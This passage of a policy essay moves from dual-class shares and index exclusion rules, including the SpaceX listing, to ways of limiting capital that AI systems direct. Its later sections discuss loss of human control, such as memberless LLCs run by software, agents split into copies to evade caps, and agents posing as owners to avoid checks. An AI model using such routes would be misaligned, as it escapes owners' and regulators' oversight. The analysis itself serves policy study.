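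The index rules did not stop the growth of dual-class shares, but they may have slowed it. Hirst and Kastiel thought in 2019 that the rules had slightly reduced the use of dual-class shares. Ritter's figures for the first year fit this, since the proportion of IPOs with dual-class shares fell from 28.3% in 2017 to 20.1% in 2018. But these percentages represent only 30 and 27 dual-class companies. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The 2017 figure was also unusually high compared with earlier years.

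Market conditions also affect the figures. Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, says dual-class shares are easier to sell in a boom. By its count, they featured in 32% of IPOs in 2021 and 14% in 2022, although S&P's ban was in force throughout. Part of this fall came from a change in which companies went public. In Ritter's data, technology companies made up 39% of IPOs in 2021 but only 16% in 2022. If technology companies and other companies had each kept their 2021 rates of dual-class shares, this change alone would have lowered the overall rate from 33% to 28%, about two-fifths of the fall in that data.

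The end of S&P's ban in April 2023 had no obvious effect at first. The overall dual-class rate in 2023 and 2024 was close to that of 2018 to 2020. It jumped in 2025, but almost all of the increase was outside technology. The rate for technology companies that year was about the same as in 2021, when the ban applied.

UP-C companies may account for some of the jump, because Ritter's definition includes them. Adams and Ferreira leave them out and put the dual-class proportion for 2025 at about 35%. S&P's readmission of dual-class companies may well have mattered more to UP-C companies than to founders who wanted control, because an owner who uses an UP-C only to save tax has less reason to accept exclusion from an index.

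The ban seems not to have discouraged many founders. In Adams and Ferreira's data, dual-class companies accounted for close to 95% of the market value of new technology listings in each year from 2020 to 2022. One would expect the ban to deter founders of the largest companies most, because those companies had the best chance of joining the S&P 500, but these founders were the most likely to accept exclusion.

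Those founders may also have had the strongest bargaining position. A study by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Adams and Ferreira review, found that dual-class companies under a founder's control rose from 3% of all IPOs in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–19. Dual-class companies with other kinds of controller did not become more common. Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money to invest, presumably because a founder who can raise billions privately doesn't have to go public on terms he dislikes.

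Private capital was therefore increasing the number of dual-class listings while the index rules may have been reducing it. A better test would compare companies that S&P might have admitted with companies it would have rejected anyway, such as those it treats as foreign. If the rule discouraged dual-class shares, their use should have grown more slowly in the first group. No study seems to have made this comparison.

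The evidence that the rules changed the details of dual-class structures is slightly better. Hirst and Kastiel report that no company sold non-voting shares in an IPO between Snap's listing and mid-2019. A small but growing number of dual-class companies also adopted sunset clauses, which turn high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years. But investors were campaigning for both changes at the time, so the index rules may not have been the main reason. Very high vote ratios also persisted. According to Renaissance Capital, some insiders had 50 votes per share at the software companies C3.ai (2020) and Expensify (2021). In 2025, the ticket seller StubHub gave its founder's shares 100 votes each.

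### How much did exclusion cost a company?

When an index excludes a company, the company loses demand from the funds that track the index. FTSE Russell's *Consultation for the Russell US Equity Indexes on the timing of IPOS* (2026) shows how much, using the example of a $30 billion offering by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Funds that track the Russell indexes of large American companies held about $2.3 trillion, but SpaceX's weight in those indexes would be only about 0.05%, because the weight depends on the shares that the public can trade. The funds would therefore buy about $1.15 billion of shares, or 3.8% of the offering. If FTSE Russell excluded SpaceX, the company would have to find other buyers for those shares.

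Losing so few buyers might not lower the price much. Hirst and Kastiel say the evidence is mixed on whether joining an index raises a company's share price. Winden reviews the research and concludes that the benefit is too small to change how founders structure their companies.

An episode in Belgium suggests that a mild private sanction can still move share prices. In the 1930s the Brussels stock exchange began to mark dual-class companies with asterisks, one for those that had been dual-class from the start and two for those that had changed later. According to a study by Moortgat and colleagues, shares in companies with two asterisks fell sharply when the marks appeared, while shares in companies with one did not react. Adams and Ferreira, who also review this study, warn that it does not allow for the tendency of share prices to move together, which makes its results look more certain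 than they are. The asterisks may also have led investors to fear a legal ban, which came in 1934.

Threatening a company's existing place in an index may discourage dual-class shares more than refusing to admit new companies that have them. The German software company SAP merged its two classes of shares in 2001, a year before new rules for German stock indexes took effect, and said it did so to keep its weight in the index. S&P exempted all existing members of its indexes, so its rule did not put this pressure on them.

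American companies rarely give up dual-class shares. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, discussed by Adams and Ferreira, found that about 18% of dual-class companies merged their classes within nine years of going public. Over the first eight years, the average gap between insiders' votes and their ownership grew from 15 to 23 percentage points, because insiders sold shares but kept their votes. Dual-class companies were at first valued more highly than similar single-class companies, but less highly from about the seventh year.

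This pattern makes the delay in S&P's rule look less like a flaw. Founders could keep their extra votes while their companies were young, when those votes seem to do the least harm, and would come under pressure to give them up once the companies were large and profitable enough for the index. But this would have worked only if index membership was valuable enough to persuade founders and they believed S&P would keep the rule.

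Researchers have also studied whether index funds press companies they already own to drop their extra votes. A 2016 study by Appel and colleagues found that dual-class shares became less common when index funds owned more of a company. *Note on Russell-based Methodologies* disputes this finding as implausible. The estimates imply that about 135 companies dropped their dual-class shares as a result, but such a change usually requires a shareholder vote and a good deal of legal work, and the three largest index-fund managers had on average only 21 staff each to oversee almost 18,000 companies.

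### Why S&P gave up

Hirst and Kastiel call index providers "reluctant regulators". Providers sell indexes that are supposed to represent the market, and every exclusion makes an index less representative. Their clients disagree about which companies to leave out. Removing a current member forces funds to trade, which costs money, and a provider with unpopular rules may lose business to a competitor. Providers also have reason to fear government regulation if they interfere too much in how companies are run. These pressures help explain why S&P exempted its existing members and why FTSE Russell set its threshold so low.

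S&P consulted its clients again in late 2022. In April 2023, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) announced that multi-class companies could again join the S&P 1500, effective immediately. Four months earlier, the European Commission had proposed requiring EU countries to allow multiple-vote shares.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, was "surprised and disappointed" by S&P's decision to admit dual-class companies, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes*. It also called S&P's reasoning opaque. S&P replied that many companies, mainly in technology, had gone public with dual-class shares since 2017, so excluding them no longer served the purpose of the index. S&P also thought that excluding new dual-class companies was inconsistent while Google and Facebook remained.

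The first of these reasons shows that an index rule becomes harder to maintain as more companies accept exclusion. The index then covers less of the market, and its provider comes under more pressure to let those companies in. Founders could therefore defeat S&P's rule if enough of them ignored it, whereas a government can still enforce a law that many companies break.

Exclusion can also lower returns for the investors it is meant to protect. Ritter finds that dual-class technology companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 beat the market by an average of 13.8 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed it by 15.4 points. Extra votes may not have caused this difference, since the most promising founders may have had the power to demand them. But an index fund that had to leave out the dual-class companies would have missed their gains whatever the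 cause.

A patient founder could lose little from exclusion. The home-rental company Airbnb went public with dual-class shares in December 2020, when S&P's ban appeared to be permanent, and joined the S&P 500 in September 2023. S&P makes most new companies wait at least a year anyway, so the ban delayed Airbnb by less than two years. The investment firm Blackstone, whose unusual share structure had also kept it out, joined at the same time.

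If the ban persuaded any founders to go public with equal voting rights, the exchanges' 1994 policy prevented them from creating extra votes at their shareholders' expense after S&P lifted the ban. Any effect the ban had on companies that listed between 2017 and 2023 should therefore outlast it.

### SpaceX and the 5% rule

FTSE Russell's rule lasted longer, partly because it excluded few companies. In February 2026 the firm asked its clients whether to relax the rule for very large IPOs, naming SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that might soon go public. It expected some of them to sell only a small fraction of their shares, which could leave the public with less than 5% of the votes.

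FTSE Russell proposed to waive the threshold for any company whose publicly traded shares had some votes and were worth more than about $14 billion. It noted that the waiver would not admit any company then outside the indexes, so the threshold was not keeping out any company of that size whose public shares had some votes.

Clients disagreed about the proposal, and many stressed the importance of voting rights. In its *Market Consultation* (2026), published on 26 May, FTSE Russell kept the 5% threshold but gave companies 12 months after joining the index to reach it if lock-ups caused the shortfall. Lock-ups are agreements that stop employees and early investors from selling their shares for some time after an IPO. FTSE Russell also decided to admit very large companies after five days of trading, rather than at its next quarterly review.

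SpaceX went public on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, in the largest IPO on record. It raised about $75 billion at first, and more than $85 billion in total after the banks sold additional shares. Adams and Ferreira report that Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights. His ten-vote shares give him 82.4% of the votes (Quartz, 2026), so the wedge between his votes and his cash-flow rights is about 40 percentage points.

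These figures suggest that SpaceX was far below the 5% threshold when it listed. If all of Musk's shares have ten votes, every 100 SpaceX shares carry about 510 votes in total. The company initially sold about 4.2% of its shares to the public, which would give the buyers about 0.8% of the votes. The public would need to hold about a quarter of the shares, with one vote each, to reach 5%.

SpaceX could nevertheless join at once. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) explains that the lock-ups would end between 180 and 366 days after the IPO, which should bring the public's votes above 5% in time. Shares held by employees and early investors can count as public once their owners are free to sell them, so SpaceX can meet the threshold without Musk giving up any votes.

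SpaceX shares opened at about $150, reached $225.64 on 16 June and closed at $153.23 on 26 June, the day funds tracking the Russell indexes bought them. Euronext reports that investors traded about $19 billion of the shares that day, almost half of it in the last few minutes. MSCI added the company on 29 June, according to Asianet Newsable. It joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, on 7 July. J.P. Morgan expected index funds to buy $4.3 billion of shares as a result, about 6% of the initial offering. The share price moved so much for other reasons that it is hard to tell how much demand from index funds affected it.

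The investment firm William Blair notes that Nasdaq has become more willing than FTSE Russell to admit companies that sell few of their shares to the public. Nasdaq also runs the exchange where SpaceX listed, so it may be able to attract companies by offering them quick entry to its index. The NYSE abandoned its voting rule in the 1980s under similar competition for listings.

S&P was stricter, but its requirements didn't concern voting rights. In April 2026 it proposed letting very large companies into the S&P 500 after six months of trading instead of 12, without a record of profits and with fewer shares in public hands. It rejected all three exceptions on 4 June, though it eased the requirement on publicly held shares for its total-market indexes (S&P Dow Jones Indices 2026). SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, so it can't join the S&P 500 yet. Musk's extra votes will not keep it out if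 it becomes profitable and enough of its shares trade publicly.

Some investors still object to dual-class shares. In May 2026, officials from pension funds in California and New York wrote to SpaceX to criticise Musk's power over the company (Fortune, 2026). They pointed out that their funds could end up owning its shares through index funds. Investors had made the same complaint about Snap nine years earlier.

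SpaceX has until late June 2027 to reach FTSE Russell's 5% threshold. Its last lock-ups should end about two weeks before that.

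## What would these cases mean for a limit on capital directed by AI?

AI-directed capital means assets whose use an AI system decides, whoever legally owns them. An AI system directs capital when it picks a fund's shares, makes purchases with a company's payment card, or holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The owners keep the profits and losses but hand over control, which the families and founders in the earlier cases fought to keep.

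In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. The economy serves people today largely because it needs their work and spending. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, firms that insist on close human supervision will fall behind. People might still own a great deal and even grow richer while deciding less and less about how the economy uses its resources.

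Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to track "the scale of unsupervised AI spending" and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest restricting AI ownership of assets or participation in markets, and taxing AI-generated revenues progressively. They propose no numbers for any of these measures. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have a strong reason to evade a limit that sacrifices a lot of value.

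Two other proposals are more specific. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a public registry that would record which assets each AI agent may trade, in which markets, up to what amount and until what date. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, sets a design goal of keeping AI voting power within a fixed fraction of the total. Neither would cap the total capital that AI systems direct, because the registry would limit each agent separately and the voting goal covers only votes.

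### What a measurement would have to count

Any estimate of the total capital directed by AI depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose an AI system recommends every trade for a $10 billion pension fund. Staff must approve the trades, except in a $1 billion portion that the system can trade alone. The system also pays $20 million of bills a year without approval. The AI-directed capital is $10 billion if recommendations count and $1 billion if they don't. A measure of unsupervised spending would include the $20 million of bills, but spending is a flow, so it can exceed the capital directed at any one time. An agent that turns over $1 million fifty times a year spends $50 million but never directs more than $1 million at once.

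American securities law already requires some disclosure based on who controls investments instead of who owns them. Since 1975, section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act has required large investment managers to report the listed shares over which they have "investment discretion", even though the shares belong to their clients. The duty falls on the manager, so a firm that lets software choose shares reports them as under its own discretion. Regulators could ask managers to mark the holdings that software chose without human approval. This would still leave out private companies, most business spending and cryptocurrency.

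### Why a minimum stake does not work

The main difference from the earlier cases is that an AI system directing someone else's assets has no cash-flow rights, so the wedge between its control and its ownership equals all of its control. When a law raises the minimum ownership for control from 6.25% to 25%, a family can comply by buying more shares. An AI system that cannot own anything fails any minimum above zero, so the rule becomes a ban unless lawmakers write it as a limit on the amount of capital, the kinds of decision or the length of time.

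The incentive argument also changes, because a controller with a small stake bears a little of the harm he does to a company, while an AI system with no stake would bear none. The system may not want private benefits in the usual sense, but it could pursue a goal that differs from its owner's, and the owner's losses would not restrain it.

Arbel and his co-authors propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, as a substitute for the missing stake. People would own the A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It would hold the money and computing power that the systems need for their goals, so a court could deter them by taking some of it away. The systems would have something to lose without having a right to profits. This deterrent depends on the systems responding predictably to incentives and on the court finding the right system to punish.

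### State laws on AI ownership

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold duties and rights, such as the right to own property. *Personhood Status* (2023), a section of the Idaho Code dating from 2022, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms and software from the definition of "person" in its state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

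The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills and objects that none has an expiry date or a scientific review. Its list wrongly describes Tennessee's law as still pending, two months after it passed. It also wrongly includes North Dakota, where legislators removed the ban from the bill. The final law there only defines "person", as Liebman explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026).

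Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar anyone from recognising an AI system as an "owner, controller, or title holder" of property, or as a company's officer, director or manager, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The assets would be attributed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system, though these could be three different people. Users and owners would be liable for harm. A parent company could also be liable if it deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money to pay damages. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's website.

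The Ohio bill uses "controller" to describe a legal status, so a fund could probably still let software choose its investments as long as the law treated a person or company as the controller. A similar bill in Missouri would require owners to keep control of any AI system that could affect people's welfare or property, according to the Missouri House of Representatives. That requirement comes closer to regulating delegation, but it doesn't limit how much capital an AI could direct.

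These laws therefore settle who can own assets and leave open how much an owner may let an AI system decide.

### Companies without human members

A company can own property even where an AI system can't. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law already allows software to run a company that has no human members. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business that its members govern largely by private agreement. His method has four steps:

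1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow the software's decisions.
3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

If a state requires an LLC to have members, the founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and leave both. This resembles a circular shareholding with nobody outside the loop. In the formula for companies that own each other, *s*/(1 − *h*), the founder's direct stake *s* is zero and the mutual stake *h* is 100%, so the result is zero divided by zero, because no person ultimately has a claim to the profits.

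The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern replied that courts would find it hard to distinguish an LLC with no members from one whose members practically cannot act. An operating agreement can, for example, require thousands of members to agree unanimously. States also usually accept the internal rules of a company from another state, so one permissive state might be enough for an LLC without members to operate in others.

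LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, agrees that algorithms can lawfully control LLCs but considers this a serious danger. He expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, and warns that they can easily move to a country or state with weaker rules. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) is more cautious about what the law allows. It concludes that an ownerless AI system can't form a corporation under existing rules but might "theoretically" create an LLC without members.

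Laws against AI personhood may not stop AI from directing capital through a company, because the legal person is the company and not the software. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. Tennessee similarly excludes software from the definition of a person, but Arbel and his co-authors note that it also recognises organisations whose members govern them through an algorithm.

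A minimum-ownership rule would also fail to limit a company of this kind. Suppose it has $100 million and buys every share in a factory. It has all the votes and all the cash flow, so its control doesn't exceed its ownership, yet software decides what the factory does. A limit on AI-directed capital would have to count the assets themselves or require every company to have a person who can overrule the software.

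*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests the opposite approach for AI systems with no identifiable owner. It would give them a form of legal personhood modelled on maritime law, which can hold a ship liable for harm when its owner is far away. That could help victims, but it would also make it easier for AI systems to hold assets in their own right.

### Bans and caps

How the earlier levers would apply to AI is largely an inference from the earlier cases, except where an author has proposed the measure.

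A law could forbid an AI system to commit assets unless a person approves. The law would apply to the owner or the firm managing the assets, and inspectors would check approval records. The obvious way to evade it would be to have someone approve everything. Someone who approves 2,000 transactions in an eight-hour day spends about 14 seconds on each. Regulators could look for actual control, as Korea does when it names the "same person" behind a group, and check how often the approver refuses or changes a proposal. But a low refusal rate could also mean that the proposals were good.

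A cap on the assets that an AI system can commit without approval would avoid the need to judge each approval. But an owner could evade it by splitting assets among copies of an agent. If the limit is $1 million per agent, 100 copies could control $100 million. Arbel and his co-authors explain that agents are difficult to count because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and because systems from several developers can work together on one task. The 1935 Act addressed a milder version of this problem by applying its 10% threshold to organised groups as well as single companies.

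Regulators could add up the assets by owner, which would stop a single owner from splitting them to stay under the limit. But if 1,000 unrelated companies each put $50 million under the same AI model, that model directs $50 billion without any company exceeding a $50 million limit. Adding up the assets by model would count the full $50 billion and make the developer responsible. The developer would then need to know what its customers' agents control, which is impossible for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

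The A-corp might make the counting easier. Its inventors expect AI systems to share control of an A-corp only with systems that have the same goals, since systems with different goals could divert its resources. The systems would then sort themselves into stable units that the law could identify. If this prediction holds, it would help more with identifying the units than with limiting their size, because a successful A-corp could keep growing.

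A limit on the scope of AI control could still allow most delegation. The Investment Company Act let some funds own shares but kept them from managing the companies. Similarly, a law could let AI systems trade shares but require people to cast the votes. This would protect human control of companies only if those people did not simply follow the system's advice.

### Taxes, deadlines and gatekeepers

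A tax would leave delegation legal but make it more expensive. Kulveit and his co-authors would tax AI-generated revenue, with companies presumably paying. The tax could instead be an annual charge on the assets that AI systems direct. If the charge is 1% and an AI system adds 3 percentage points to an investor's return, the investor pays it and keeps the system. If the system adds half a point, the investor goes back to human managers. The charge would therefore discourage the least useful delegation first and have little effect on the most capable systems.

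Exemptions would be a bigger problem than they were for the American tax on dividends. A parent company had to hold a very large stake to escape that tax, but if lawmakers exempted decisions that a person had approved, companies could qualify by paying someone to sign off on them. A tax on revenue also requires separating what AI earned from what the staff, machines and brand earned.

A third approach would suspend an AI system's authority when a set condition is met, as the EU's breakthrough rule suspends extra votes after a successful bid. The condition could be a date, a large loss or a vote of the owners. The registry that Arbel and his co-authors propose would enforce expiry dates, because a transaction made after an agent's authority expired would fail to verify. Banks and brokers could enforce the suspension by refusing the system's payments or trades.

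Unlike the breakthrough rule, an automatic deadline needs no bidder, but owners could renew the system's authority without thinking. An AI system could sign a ten-year contract the day before its authority ended, so the law would also have to limit how long its commitments last. A rule that suspended many trading systems after the same market fall might make the fall worse by removing buyers along with sellers.

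The last way to enforce a limit is through the businesses that AI agents need, which could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Arbel and his co-authors would make businesses and platforms check an agent's registration before dealing with it. Those that failed to check might share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. The registry's limits could then work like a credit card limit.

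They doubt that businesses would do enough voluntarily. Some customers prefer secrecy, others would rather not know, and an agent can lie about who it is. People injured by an AI-operated vehicle do not choose whom they deal with. The history of dual-class shares supports this view. The New York Stock Exchange gave up its voting rule when rivals competed for listings, and S&P gave up its exclusion after many companies had accepted it. A legal duty on all banks would be harder to avoid than one index provider's policy.

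But the registry would impose no new checks on people acting for themselves, so an agent with its owner's password could avoid the checks by passing as the owner. A bank would have to work out which of them was giving the instructions. A limit on each transaction can also understate how much an agent can spend. If an agent may commit $10,000 in each transaction, it can spend $10 million in 1,000 transactions unless the registry also limits the total.

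### Control without ownership at Anthropic

People can also control a company without owning any of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one is for sale.

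| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | Company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

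The Trust's stock gives it no cash-flow rights, so its wedge equals all of its control, as an AI system's would. The founders' single Class F share has a wedge of 50.1 percentage points, but the founders' personal wedge is smaller if they also own ordinary shares. The structure could probably satisfy FTSE Russell's 5% rule if the public held about a tenth of the Class A shares, because Class A has 49.9% of the general votes.

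The Trust's lack of ownership is deliberate. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement insulates the trustees from financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. The usual argument for a minimum stake is that an owner bears part of the loss from a bad decision. The Trust reverses this reasoning, because a trustee with no shares gains nothing from a decision that is profitable but harmful. A law that required every controller to own a minimum stake would rule out using trustees with no financial interest as a check on an AI company.

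It is less clear how independent the Trust will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders leave. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that the trust agreement was not public before the listing, and that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

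Even so, the trustees are identifiable people with fixed terms, and a court can order them to act. An AI system with the same powers would likewise need an end date for its authority and someone able to replace it before then.

### Objections to the comparison

The most important objection is that owners can take their assets back. An investor can switch off a trading program, whereas a founder with 52.6% of the votes can refuse to leave. On this view, the wedge between control and ownership is harmless because the AI system has control only while the owner allows it. The objection is strong for a small investor with a simple program. It is weaker for a company whose competitors all use AI, since Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business, and for the company Bayern describes, where nobody is left to switch the software off.

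These cases suggest that the cost of taking control back from an AI matters as much as the amount of capital it directs. A company that would lose 2% of its profits by returning a decision to its staff can easily do so, but the owner's right to revoke the delegation is worth little if the company would lose 60% because it no longer employs anyone who can do the work. A regulator could test how easily companies can take control back by requiring them to run briefly without the AI.

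Liability is another safeguard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood and that responsibility for companies still leads back to identifiable people. An owner who must pay for an AI system's mistakes has good reason to supervise it. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how hard it could be to hold a founder liable for agents that acted without supervision. *How to Count AIs* also favours limited liability for A-corp owners. If someone puts $100,000 into an A-corp that causes $10 million of damage, they lose at most that $100,000, or 1% of the damage. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would address this shortfall more directly than a cap on what the AI system may decide.

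A cap could also lower returns. Kulveit and his co-authors accept this, and warn that if only some countries impose limits, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. This problem was smaller in the earlier cases. Israel could shorten its pyramids without becoming much less productive than its neighbours, but a country that kept AI out of investment decisions might fall behind if AI made those decisions much better. The size of the loss depends on how good the systems become, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

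Family groups may be the wrong comparison. Each had a controller with its own interests, and a government could name that controller and take or dilute its shares. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a loss of people's influence that needs no plan and no single controller, only many companies following their own incentives. Breaking up the largest holder would not stop that. Postwar Japan is a closer parallel, because managers there gained control through many small stakes after the families had gone. But those managers had to cooperate with one another, while thousands of copies of one AI model might make the same choice without any contact.
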